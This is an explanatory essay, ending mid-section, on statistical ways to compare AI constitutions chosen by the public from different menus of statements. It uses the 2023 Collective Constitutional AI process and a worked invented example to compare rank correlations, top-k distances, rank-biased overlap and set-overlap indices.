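# How to measure agreement between sets of collectively chosen principles

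## What is compared when a public chooses from different lists of statements

AI developers sometimes ask members of the public to choose the principles a system should follow. Participants usually vote on short statements, such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", and the organisers turn the most widely supported ones into rules. The same people might have chosen different rules if they had voted on a different list of statements. A researcher can test how much the list matters by running the process with two lists and measuring how similar the results are. There are several ways to measure this, and the same two results can look very similar by one measure and very different by another.

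In one run of such a process, the menu is the list of statements that participants can vote on, and the outcome is what the run produces. The statements that the organisers select and word as rules make up a principle set. A principle set is also called a constitution when developers use it in Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic. In that method, one model decides which of two possible responses to a prompt better fits a written principle, and those decisions then guide the training of the chatbot.

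Someone has to decide which statements the public can choose from. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens help to draft, and keep revising, constitutions for national AI models, with Denmark as their example. They concede that whoever designs such a procedure makes value-laden choices that no democratic vote has necessarily authorised. The opening list of statements is another such choice.

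*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues from democratic theory that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that elicit it, and that polls, votes and algorithms yield only "reasonable representations" of it. If this is right, comparing the outcomes from two lists of statements can show how far the result depends on the list, but not which list was the correct one. A reasonable representation must still not be arbitrary and must respond to real changes in what people want, so an outcome that changes with the list while opinions stay the same does badly by that standard.

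### From submitted statements to a set of principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that screening questions excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on Polis, an open-source web application that shows one short statement at a time and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, a participant could add a statement for others to vote on.

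The organisers wrote 21 seed statements because the first participants needed something to vote on, and because people in pilots without examples had proposed out-of-scope statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found a similar median of 23 seed statements across 119 Polis conversations. The organisers based seven of the seeds on principles Anthropic already used and tried to cover a range of views with the rest.

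The process drew 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated them, using criteria the organisers had set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements asking for something a written principle could not bring about. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for that last reason, since the model could not report anything. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 blog post on the project, the organisers acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree with some of these decisions.

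The organisers write only the seed statements on the menu. The rest depends on what participants submit and moderators accept, and the menu keeps changing while people vote. Participants also see only part of it. They cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, so the average participant judged at most one in eight of the 275 statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) add in *Polis*, the developers' own description of the software, that statements submitted early collect more votes, and that people who vote early don't see later statements unless they come back.

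Polis then does two things with the votes. It places the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. It also gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus. This is the estimated probability that a member of a group agrees with the statement, multiplied across all the groups. For a statement s and k groups,

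GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₖ(s),

where, for each group g,

P_g(s) = (1 + number of "agree" votes on s in group g) ÷ (2 + number of all votes on s in group g).

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few people have voted. A pass counts among "all votes", so it lowers the score.

Multiplying the groups' scores gives a small group something close to a veto. Suppose 95 of 100 voters in a large group agree with a statement, but only 4 of 20 in a small group do. Overall support is 99 out of 120, or 82.5%, yet the score is 96/102 × 5/22, about 0.21. A statement supported by 80 of the 100 and 16 of the 20 has slightly lower overall support, at 80%, but its score is 81/102 × 17/22, about 0.61.

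The score also depends on how many groups there are and who is in them. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a documentation page for Polis, warns that the number can vary significantly with the groups. Polis forms the groups from votes on the whole menu, so replacing a few statements could change the scores of those that stayed, even if nobody changed their mind about them.

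In the 2023 data, Polis found two opinion groups. The statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, but did not determine a cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic had written for its own models, then took public statements from the highest score downwards until these also contained 95 ideas. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which a statement reaches with roughly 85% agreement in each of the two groups. They matched the number of ideas because they had not modified their training algorithms and thought that a constitution similar in length and density to the original was more likely to work with them. They acknowledge that they could have chosen another threshold, or kept every statement and weighted it by its score.

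Three people then merged statements that expressed the same idea and settled their disagreements by consensus. For example, they combined three statements, one against racist or sexist remarks, one against encouraging racism and one against discrimination by race or sexual preference, into a single principle. They did this so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic was not sure that this was right, since keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better.

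The last step was to reword the statements as instructions for choosing between responses, because Constitutional AI works by making such choices. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This small change in wording turns a requirement into a comparison, so the model must pick a response even if both are rude. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains the final list of 75 principles.

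Whether the 21 seeds shaped that list is a small version of the menu question. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because the moderated menu had 275 statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They ran the full process only once, so they had no second outcome to compare, but their appendices allow a rough check. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear almost word for word among the 75 principles, including those on torture and slavery, threats to humanity, and being as helpful as possible. The cut lay slightly above the median score, so somewhat under half of all the statements cleared it, and the seeds seem to have done about as well as the rest of the menu. This is weak evidence, because the seeds may still have influenced what participants thought of submitting or how the opinion groups formed. Finding out would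 take another run with different seeds.

### Four levels of outcome

If someone ran the process again with a different list of statements, the two outcomes could agree or differ at four levels: the ranking of the statements, the selected set, the meaning of the principles, and the behaviour they produce.

The ranking is the full order of the statements by score. It keeps the most information about the vote, including which statements only just missed the cut. The obvious way to compare two rankings is a rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings of the same items agree, but two different menus do not contain the same items. The order is also hard to read as a list of priorities. Participants on Polis say whether they agree with a statement but not how much it matters to them, and Small and colleagues accept that the platform is weaker at questions of priority. A high rank therefore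 shows broad agreement with a statement, though people may not care much about it.

Once the organisers select the principles, their ranking is lost. A principle that scored 0.96 and one that scored 0.73 are both in the set, while a statement that scored 0.72 is left out. A researcher can count how many principles two sets share, given a rule for when two principles count as the same. A small change in score near the cut-off can alter this count, while a large change that doesn't cross the cut-off has no effect on it.

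Counting identical sentences misses agreement when two groups express the same idea in different words. Researchers can instead compare the sets by meaning, that is, by what the principles require. Two sets may require nearly the same conduct without sharing a sentence, or opposite conduct because of a single "not". To compare meaning, researchers can use embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together), ask human judges to pair up the principles, or measure how the principles follow from or contradict one another.

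Most people presumably care about behaviour in the end. To compare it, one can give each principle set to the same executor, meaning the model or voting rule that turns principles into decisions, and record how often the decisions coincide across a set of cases. The result depends on the cases, because a rule about medical advice makes no difference to a conversation about cooking. It also depends on the executor. Huang and colleagues included their principles independently of each other and left the model to trade them off when they conflict, so another model could reach different decisions from the same text. A model trained on a set of principles also may not follow them. *Collective Constitutional AI* did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, said researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows a specific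 principle.

Results that are identical at one of these levels should also be identical at the levels below it. With the same menu and cut-off, identical rankings give identical sets, which have the same meaning and should lead the same executor to behave the same way, apart from any randomness in the model. Results that are only nearly identical at one level can still differ substantially at a lower one. For example, two sets that differ in one principle out of 75 may lead to opposite decisions in every case which that principle governs. Two quite different texts can also produce the same behaviour on every case that a researcher tries, so identical behaviour does not show that the texts agree.

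The 2023 project also supplies a real pair of principle sets: the 75 public principles and the 58 in the constitution that Anthropic's employees wrote. Only the public principles came from a public vote. Anthropic's staff curated theirs from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from their own experience with language models. Differences between the lists may therefore come from who chose, how they chose or what they chose from, and the comparison cannot separate these. Only one of the lists is ranked. The measurement problem is still the same, which is to find out how alike two differently worded lists of principles are. Because the team trained a model on each list, researchers can compare the models' behaviour as well as the texts.

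### Similarity, distance and metrics

A similarity measure is any rule that scores how alike two outcomes are, usually from 0 to 1, where 1 means the outcomes are identical under that rule. A distance is 0 for identical outcomes and increases as they differ more. If a similarity s lies between 0 and 1, then 1 − s can serve as a distance. Both numbers carry the same information but can leave readers with different impressions. For example, Huang and colleagues put the overlap between the public and the developer-written principles at roughly 50%, which *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's constitution, restates as 50% divergence.

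People in this field use "metric" loosely for almost any number; group-aware consensus is a "metric" in that sense, although it scores one statement and compares nothing. In mathematics the word has a stricter meaning. A metric is a distance d that satisfies the following axioms for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

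Some sensible measures of agreement break these axioms. Whether a measure satisfies the first depends on whether it compares wording or meaning. Two principle sets that say the same thing in different words are different texts, but a measure of meaning should put them at distance 0. The second axiom, symmetry, fails for any measure of the share of one set that appears in another. If all four principles on a short list also appear on a list of eight, the share is 100% for the short list and 50% for the long one.

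The third is the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two sets never exceed the sum of their distances to any third set. A judge who counts two principles as the same whenever they share an idea can violate it. If three sets each contain one principle, "be truthful", "be truthful and kind", and "be kind", this judge will put the second at distance 0 from both of the others, but the first and third at distance 1 from each other. This matters when a researcher has more than two runs. With a true metric, if the outcome of menu 2 is within 0.1 of the outcomes of both menu 1 and menu 3, then the outcomes of menus 1 and 3 can differ by at most 0.2. If the measure breaks the inequality, the researcher has to compare menus 1 and 3 directly.

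### Two menus, two outcomes

In an invented example, an organiser puts two menus of eight statements each to the same public in separate runs. Six statements, a to f, appear on both menus. The organiser ranks the statements on each menu by votes and selects the top five from each.

| Statement | Place with menu 1 | Place with menu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a. honesty | 1 | 1 |
| b. privacy | 3 | 5 |
| c. no racism or sexism | 5 | 3 |
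| d. politeness | 7 | 8 |
| e. admitting uncertainty | 6 | 6 |
| f. creativity | 8 | 7 |
| g. give balanced information on political questions | 2 | not on the menu |
| h. refuse to give medical advice | 4 | not on the menu |
| i. present all sides of a political issue | not on the menu | 2 |
| j. give medical advice when asked | not on the menu | 4 |

Ranking 1 is therefore a, g, b, h, c, e, d, f, and ranking 2 is a, i, c, j, b, e, f, d. The first principle set is a, g, b, h and c, and the second is a, i, c, j and b. Statement i is a rewording of g, and j is the reverse of h.

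The votes are made up, but most of the statements have real counterparts. The public constitution of 2023 contains principles on subjects a to f. It also has one on balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, which is close to both g and i. The developer-written constitution has a principle against offering medical advice, as in h.

The same public can endorse h in one run and j in the other because neither menu offers an alternative to its own statement on medical advice, and people who see some sense in both positions can agree with whichever one they are shown. When both sides of a question are on the same menu, the public may adopt neither. In the real process, Huang and colleagues included among the 21 seeds one statement that put the common good above individual preferences or rights and another that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.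 Neither found enough consensus across the opinion groups to enter the constitution.

Both outcomes of the invented example rank honesty first. Privacy and the rule against racism and sexism are in both top fives, but they swap positions. The statements in second place are different if we compare their wording, but nearly the same if we compare their meaning. If a user asks about a rash, a chatbot that follows the first set will refuse to advise them, while one that follows the second will give advice. Readers may want to choose their own score for how alike the two outcomes are, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical.

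## Comparing rankings of endorsed statements

The two menus in the example share six statements. The public ranks them a, b, c, e, d, f with menu 1 and a, c, b, e, f, d with menu 2. The rank correlation of two orders is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

To calculate Kendall's tau, a researcher goes through every pair of statements and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If they do, the pair is concordant, and if they don't, it is discordant. Six statements form 15 pairs. Only two of these are discordant, b with c and d with f. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n statements,

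τ = (C − D) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2] = (13 − 2) ÷ 15 = 0.73.

Put another way, 87% of the pairs are in the same order and 13% are in the opposite order, and tau is the difference.

Spearman's rho depends on how many places each statement moves. If δ is the difference between a statement's two positions, then, in the form that Lin, Li and Guo (2017), in *Consensus measure of rankings*, give,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of δ²) ÷ [n(n² − 1)].

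Four of the six statements move by one place, so the sum is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

Tau and rho can therefore give quite different numbers for the same two rankings, and either can be higher. Because rho squares the differences in rank, one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If honesty fell from first place to last and the other five statements each moved up one place, tau would be 0.33 and rho only 0.14. A tau of 0.73 in one study and a rho of 0.89 in another are not evidence that the second process was more stable.

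With only six statements, both numbers are also coarse. Each further discordant pair lowers tau by 0.13. Of the 720 possible orders of six statements, 20 have two or fewer discordant pairs with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well less than 3% of the time. But beating chance is weak evidence of agreement, since we wouldn't expect the same public to rank statements at random. The tau between two runs that use the same menu is a better baseline.

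### Ties

Ties are common in this kind of data. In the 2023 process, 275 statements received scores from 0.04 to 0.96, a range with only 93 possible values when rounded to two decimals.

If two statements tie in one ranking, the pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The usual correction, which *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) sets out among its definitions, also shrinks the denominator:

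τ = (C − D) ÷ √[(N − t₁)(N − t₂)],

where N is the number of pairs and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Suppose b and c tied in the first run. There would be 13 concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one tie, and tau would be 12/√(14 × 15) = 0.83. Without the correction it would be 12/15 = 0.80. This is also the average of the two values that tau would take if someone broke the tie first one way and then the other, 0.73 and 0.87. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians devised the uncorrected version for judging a ranking against a reference and the corrected one for cases where neither ranking is the reference. Two menus are normally a case of the latter kind.

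The number of discordant pairs can also serve as a distance in place of tau. *Partial rankings* (2018) describes a version in which a pair tied in only one ranking adds a penalty p between 0 and 1. If b and c are tied in the first run and p = ½, the distance falls from 2 to 1.5.

None of these versions counts a tie as agreement when both rankings tie the same pair. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of how to judge automatic evaluation metrics, gives an example with 15 pairs in which one metric gets one pair wrong and another gets six wrong, if ties must also be predicted correctly. The existing variants of tau score the first metric about the same as the second, or lower. Similarly, if two runs both rank a dozen statements as equally popular, tau doesn't count that as agreement.

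### When the lists contain different statements

Both correlations need the same items in both lists, as Lin and colleagues point out. The calculation above therefore left out g, h, i and j, the only statements that differ between the menus. Replacing i and j in the second run with any two statements, including "flatter the user", would leave tau at 0.73. The rule on medical advice reverses between the runs, but neither correlation reflects this.

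The restricted correlation shows only whether the new statements changed the order of the old ones. This could happen in Polis because the software forms its opinion groups from votes on all the statements. A low tau on the shared statements would be a reason to look for such an effect, but a high tau is weak evidence that the two outcomes are alike.

Search engines raise a similar problem, since two engines rarely return the same ten pages. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, extended Kendall's distance to lists of the k highest-ranked items that need not contain the same items. They take every pair of items that appear in at least one of the lists and add up penalties:

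- If both items are in both lists, the penalty is 1 if their order differs and 0 if it doesn't.
- If both are in one list and only one of them is in the other, the penalty is 0 if the item in both lists ranks higher where the two appear together, and 1 if it ranks lower.
- If each item is in a different list, the penalty is 1.
- If both are in one list and neither is in the other, the penalty is p, which the researcher chooses.

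The top-five lists in the example are a, g, b, h, c and a, i, c, j, b. Together they contain seven statements, which form 21 pairs. Statements b and c appear in both lists in opposite orders, which adds 1. Of the twelve pairs that fall under the second rule, six add 1 each, because g ranks above b and c, h above c, i above b and c, and j above b. The four pairs that combine g or h with i or j add 4 in total. The pairs (g, h) and (i, j) add p each, so the distance is 11 + 2p.

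Fagin and colleagues call p = 0 the "optimistic" choice, because it counts only pairs known to be in opposite orders. They call p = ½ "neutral", because nothing in the second list shows whether g or h should come first. To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by the largest possible distance, which is the distance between two lists with nothing in common. For two top fives, this maximum is 25 with p = 0 and 35 with p = ½, so the example gives 11/25 = 0.44 with p = 0 and 12/35 = 0.34 with p = ½. The higher penalty makes the lists look more alike because p affects 20 pairs in lists with nothing in common but only two in the example, so the maximum increases by 10 and the distance by only 1.

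A distance of 0.44 is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Fagin and colleagues used the p = 0 version to compare the top 50 results of seven search engines, averaging over 750 queries. AOL Search and MSN Search, which got part of their data from the same supplier, were 0.28 apart. HotBot, which also used that supplier but seemed to rank pages differently, was 0.52 from AOL. AltaVista and HotBot were 0.94 apart. The distance between the two menus falls between the first two of these, although distances for lists of five and lists of 50 are not strictly comparable.

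It also helps to separate the effect of membership from the effect of order. *An LSH Index for Computing Kendall's Tau over Top-k Lists* (Pal and Michel, 2014) shows that two lists with n items in common are at least (k − n)² apart when p = 0. With three shared statements out of five, the minimum is 4, which would require the unshared statements to be at the bottom of both lists. The other 7 points come from the order, mostly because the unshared statements are in second and fourth place. The total of 11 is slightly more than the distance of 10 between two lists of the same five statements in opposite orders. That is odd for a constitution, because if the organisers discard the ranking after selection, a complete reversal changes nothing, while swapping h for j changes what the chatbot tells people about their health.

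A more serious problem with using this distance to compare menus is that it treats a statement that was not offered as one that lost. The second and third rules assume that an item missing from a list ranks below the items on it. That is reasonable for a search engine's top ten, but statement g is missing from the second top five because nobody could vote for it, and the public might have put it first. Ten of the 11 points in the example depend on treating statements this way. Only one point, for b and c, reflects a disagreement between two votes that both took place. The distance still fairly describes how far apart the two lists are, but it is not evidence that people ranked anything differently.

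This distance breaks the triangle inequality, which matters when comparing more than two lists. Suppose one list ranks honesty then privacy, a second ranks honesty then creativity, and a third ranks creativity then politeness. With p = 0, the distance is 1 from the first to the second and 2 from the second to the third, but 4 from the first to the third. Fagin and colleagues prove that the violations are limited to a constant factor. They also offer a true metric, which places every missing item at position k + 1 and adds up how far each item moves. In the earlier example, g and i each move four places, and b, c, h and j each move two. The total is 16 out of a possible 30, or 0.53.

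### Average overlap and rank-biased overlap

Another approach is to go down both lists together and compute, at each depth, the share of statements so far that appear in both. At depth 1 both runs list only honesty, so the agreement is 1. At depth 2 the lists are a, g and a, i, so it is ½. At the next three depths it is 1/3, 1/4 and 3/5. The mean of these five numbers, 0.54, is the average overlap of the top fives. Fagin and colleagues call one minus the average overlap the intersection metric, and it does satisfy the triangle inequality.

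Average overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top, because a statement that both runs rank first counts at every depth, while one that both rank fifth counts only at the last. The average also depends on order. If the second run had kept b ahead of c, the two lists would have shared two statements at depths 3 and 4, and the average would have been 0.65.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap, which replaces the plain average with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step. This p has nothing to do with the penalty in the top-k distance. If A_d is the agreement at depth d,

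RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …).

With p = 0.8, the full lists of eight give the following:

| Depth | Statements in both lists so far | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
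| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

The contributions add up to 0.50, but the formula is for lists that go on indefinitely. The eight weights here add up to only 0.83, so without a correction, two identical rankings of eight statements would score 0.83. Dividing by that maximum gives 0.60. Corsi and Urbano describe the more usual solution, which is to assume that the agreement at the last depth continues beyond the end of the list. This gives 0.63. That assumption makes sense for a search engine with thousands of further results, but a menu of eight has no further statements, so dividing by the maximum seems the better choice here. Reporting 0.50 without explaining this makes the process look less stable than it was.

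The parameter p is the probability that a reader who starts at the top of the list continues to the next item after each one. The reader sees 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is five for p = 0.8, ten for 0.9 and 20 for 0.95. Because the first statement counts at every depth, it affects the score even more than the weights in the table suggest. With p = 0.8, first place alone accounts for 40% of the possible score and the first five places for 86%. In the example, most of the agreement comes from both runs putting honesty first.

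It is not clear that anyone uses a list of principles in this way. A person searching the web may well give up after five results, but training a model on 75 principles uses all of them. If the organisers keep every principle above a cut-off and then drop the order, all places above the cut-off matter equally and those below it don't matter, which no value of p can describe. Even in search, the choice of p is partly a matter of convenience. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, settled on values between 0.80 and 0.95 after trying four or five by hand to see which agreed best with an older measure. A researcher comparing lists of principles should at least report results for several values of p.

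Ties affect these scores too. Suppose h and c had tied for fourth place in the first run. At depth 4, the agreement would be 0.25 if h counted as fourth and 0.50 if c did, because c is also in the other list's top four. Corsi and Urbano distinguish two meanings of a tie. If it means that nobody knows which statement is ahead, the agreement should be the average, 0.375. If it means that both statements really are fourth, both belong in the top four, which then has five members, and their formula gives 2 × 2/(5 + 4) = 0.44.

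Many programs break ties by an item's identification number. Corsi and Urbano warn that this inflates the similarity between two rankings, because tied items appear in the same order in both. This could easily happen with Polis statements if an analyst sorted tied statements by order of submission and both runs began with the same seed statements. The treatment of ties changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of 9,256 pairs of search rankings with ties, and in about 70% of pairs in simulated rankings where about half of the items were tied.

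### A high correlation with a different top

On a long list, tau can stay high even when the statements at the top change completely. Suppose two runs rank the same 275 statements by popularity, and the organisers keep the top 120 from each. In the second run, the ten statements that were most popular in the first fall to places 121 to 130, so none of them is kept, and the 120 statements ranked just below them each move up ten places. Only 1,200 of the 37,675 pairs change order, so tau is 0.94 and rho is 0.95.

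A menu with many plainly unpopular statements would raise tau, because every run would put them last. Search researchers have met the same problem with real data. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examines a comparison in which people and a language model each judged the results of 75 search systems. The two rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.89, but some systems were so poor that any method would have put them near the bottom. Without the lowest 15, tau fell to 0.84. That is still high, but the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 8% of the pairs, and one system that scored 0.81 with the language model scored only 0.63 with people.

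Tau can also understate agreement. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) ranked Wikipedia pages by several measures of importance. Some of the rankings were almost identical among the well-known pages but had a low tau, because the order of the many obscure pages was mostly noise. Vigna therefore gives more weight to pairs near the top. Lin and colleagues mention τ_AP, a variant of tau with the same purpose. With the first run as the reference, τ_AP is 0.72 for the six shared statements, almost the same as the ordinary tau. But swapping privacy and the rule against racism and sexism lowers τ_AP by 0.20, while swapping politeness and creativity lowers it by only 0.08. Each swap lowers the ordinary tau by 0.13.

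Putting more weight on the top ranks can exaggerate disagreement. In the imaginary case with 275 statements, the organisers would have kept 110 of their 120 principles, but rank-biased overlap with p = 0.8 is 0.03 because the two lists share nothing in their first ten places. With p = 0.99, it is 0.74. Someone could therefore cite the tau of 0.94 to call the process stable, or the 0.03 to call it arbitrary.

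### Bunched scores

Ranks can also change greatly when opinion has hardly changed. When many statements have nearly the same score, a small difference in votes moves a statement past many others.

The 2023 statements in *Collective Constitutional AI* had a mean score of 0.64 and a median of 0.70, which suggests a tail of unpopular statements, with most of the rest bunched higher up. For the typical statement, the share of participants who agreed exceeded the share who disagreed by 75 percentage points. The cut-off of 0.723 was only 0.023 above the median, so it fell where many statements had similar scores.

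Scores near the cut-off had a standard error of roughly 0.05. This estimate assumes that the two opinion groups were the same size, that 85% of each group agreed, and that the voters were independent random draws from fixed groups. The 38,252 votes average about 139 per statement, or about 70 from each group. The standard error of each group's agreement rate is then √(0.85 × 0.15/70), or 0.043. The score is the product of the two rates, so its standard error is about √2 × 0.85 × 0.043, or 0.05. The estimate is probably too low for many statements, because those submitted late collected fewer votes and a new run would also form new groups.

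A standard error of 0.05 is about twice the gap between the median and the cut-off. On these assumptions, a statement whose true score was at the median would have about a one in three chance of clearing the cut-off in any given run. About 137 statements scored between the median of 0.70 and the maximum of 0.96, an average of five per hundredth of a point, with probably more near the median. An error of 0.05 would therefore move a statement past 25 or more others in the ranking. Since both runs contain such errors, a statement's two scores would typically differ by about 0.07 even if the menu, the groups and everyone's opinions stayed the same.

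If a statement falls from 100th place to 140th when the menu changes, the fall may be due to chance, but a fall from 5th place to 140th would be much harder to explain by chance.

### Comparing endorsement rates

One remedy is to go back to the votes and compare the rates of agreement themselves. Suppose that the six shared statements in the example had these shares of participants in favour:

| Statement | Menu 1 | Menu 2 |
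|---|---|---|
| a. honesty | 95% | 95% |
| b. privacy | 86% | 84% |
| c. no racism or sexism | 84% | 86% |
| e. admitting uncertainty | 80% | 80% |
| d. politeness | 61% | 60% |
| f. creativity | 60% | 61% |

The ranks are the same as before, so tau is still 0.73. But no rate has changed by more than two points, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is 0.995. Both swaps are between statements that the public supports about equally. In this case the correlation of rates describes opinion better, and tau makes opinion look less stable than it is. If privacy had fallen from 86% to 65%, the correlation of rates would have reflected the size of the change.

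However, a correlation of rates ignores any change that affects all statements equally. If every figure in the second column were ten points lower, the correlation would still be 0.995. This would make no difference to an organiser who kept the five best statements, but one who kept every statement with at least 80% support would keep only one of these six instead of four. The average absolute difference between the columns reflects the shift, rising from one point to ten, and is easy to report alongside the correlation.

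A few very unpopular statements can also inflate a correlation of rates, just as the poor search systems inflated tau. If the true scores on a long menu have a standard deviation of 0.20, and each run adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs with the same menu should correlate at about 0.94. Among statements near the cut-off, where the true scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same error would reduce the correlation to about 0.5. The correlation for the whole menu is therefore a poor guide to the statements whose selection is in doubt, and a separate correlation for those is worth calculating.

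Comparing rates also doesn't account for statements that appear on only one menu. It doesn't show how the organisers' cut-off affects small differences either, since a statement can fall from just above the cut-off to just below it while barely changing the correlation.

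## Counting the principles two sets share

After the cut-off, each set in the example has five principles: a, g, b, h and c from menu 1, and a, i, c, j and b from menu 2. The simplest way to compare the sets is to count the principles that appear in both. The strictest rule treats two principles as the same only if their wording is identical, so g and i count as different principles even though i rewords g. By this rule, the sets share three principles (a, b and c) and together contain seven different ones.

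### Jaccard, Dice and overlap coefficients

Three formulas turn this count into a score from 0 to 1:

- The Jaccard index divides the number of shared principles by the number of different principles in the two sets together. Here it is 3/7 = 0.43.
- The Dice coefficient divides twice the number of shared principles by the sum of the two sizes, which gives 6/10 = 0.60.
- The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared principles by the size of the smaller set, which gives 3/5 = 0.60.

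The Jaccard index comes from botany. Podani (2021), in *The wonder of the Jaccard coefficient*, traces it to a 1901 footnote in which Paul Jaccard compared two regions of the Swiss Alps. One had 470 plant species and the other had 350. They shared 295 of the 525 species found in total, or 56%.

The Dice coefficient equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so the two always rank pairs of sets in the same order. Reporting a Dice coefficient of 0.60 instead of the equivalent Jaccard index of 0.43 makes a process look more stable without adding information. One practical reason to prefer Jaccard when comparing more than two sets is that one minus the Jaccard index satisfies the triangle inequality, while one minus the Dice coefficient does not, as Warrens (2008) points out in *Similarity coefficients for binary data*. For example, under Dice, a set containing only honesty and a set containing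 only privacy are each 1/3 away from a set containing both, but they are 1 away from each other, which exceeds the 2/3 that the inequality allows.

The overlap coefficient differs from Dice only when the sets differ in size. Suppose the organisers kept only principles a, i and c from menu 2. The sets would then share two of their six distinct principles, so Jaccard would be 0.33, Dice 0.50 and the overlap coefficient 0.67. The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever the larger set contains all of the smaller one. A constitution containing only the honesty principle would therefore score 1 against either set in the example.

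If two sets differ in size, it helps to know how much of their disagreement comes from that. Podani describes a way to split one minus the Jaccard index into two parts, one for replacement and one for the difference in size. If one set has u principles that the other lacks, and the other has v that the first lacks, the replacement part is twice the smaller of u and v, divided by the number of distinct principles across both sets. The size part is the rest. If a set of five principles and a set of three have two in common, u is 3 and v is 1, so each part is 2/6 and the difference in size accounts for half of the disagreement.

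The choice of formula also matters for the real pair of constitutions from 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports an overlap of roughly 50%, based on labelling each principle with a one- or two-word summary and looking for overlaps. If 50% means half of the shorter list, the 75 public and 58 developer-written principles have 29 in common, and the Jaccard index is only 0.28. If 50% is itself a Jaccard index, the two lists share about 44 principles, or three quarters of the shorter list.

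### Rejected or never offered

Politeness is missing from both sets because the public ranked it too low, while g is missing from the second set because menu 2 did not include it. The Jaccard index treats these cases alike, as does the distance between top-five lists.

A researcher can separate them by repeating the count on the six statements that both menus offered. Both runs selected a, b and c from these and left out d, e and f, so the Jaccard index is 3/3 = 1.00. The fall from 1.00 to 0.43 comes entirely from availability, because g, h, i and j were each on only one menu.

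The 0.43 measures how similar the two constitutions are as texts, which is what matters to someone who will live with the result. The 1.00 measures whether the public made the same choices when it had the chance to. Reporting only the 0.43 may give the impression that people changed their minds, but the 1.00 alone leaves out that two fifths of each constitution depended on which principles people were offered.

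Biologists have a similar problem when they compare lists of active genes from two microarrays, chips that each test for a fixed set of genes. *Transcriptional Analysis of the Pre-Erythrocytic Stages of the Rodent Malaria Parasite* excluded every gene that was not on both chips before testing whether the overlap could be due to chance. That makes sense for checking whether two experiments agree, because the manufacturer's choice of genes is not of interest. A researcher studying menus is investigating the choice of what to include, and so needs the count both with and without the unshared statements.

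Measures of agreement differ on whether to count shared rejections. The Jaccard index ignores them, while the simple matching coefficient counts every statement that both runs selected or both rejected. Warrens quotes the microbiologist Peter Sneath, who thought it beside the point to count "absence of feathers" when comparing two bacteria. For principles, it seems reasonable to count a shared rejection if both menus offered the statement. Without that condition, the number of shared rejections has no limit, because anyone can think of more statements that neither menu contained.

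### Correcting for chance

Three shared principles out of five may sound like a lot, but two random selections would do almost as well. Each run selects five of its eight statements, so a statement on both menus has a chance of 5/8 × 5/8 = 0.39 of entering both sets. With six such statements, random selections share 2.34 principles on average. The usual correction is

corrected score = (observed − expected) ÷ (maximum − expected) = (3 − 2.34) ÷ (5 − 2.34) = 0.25.

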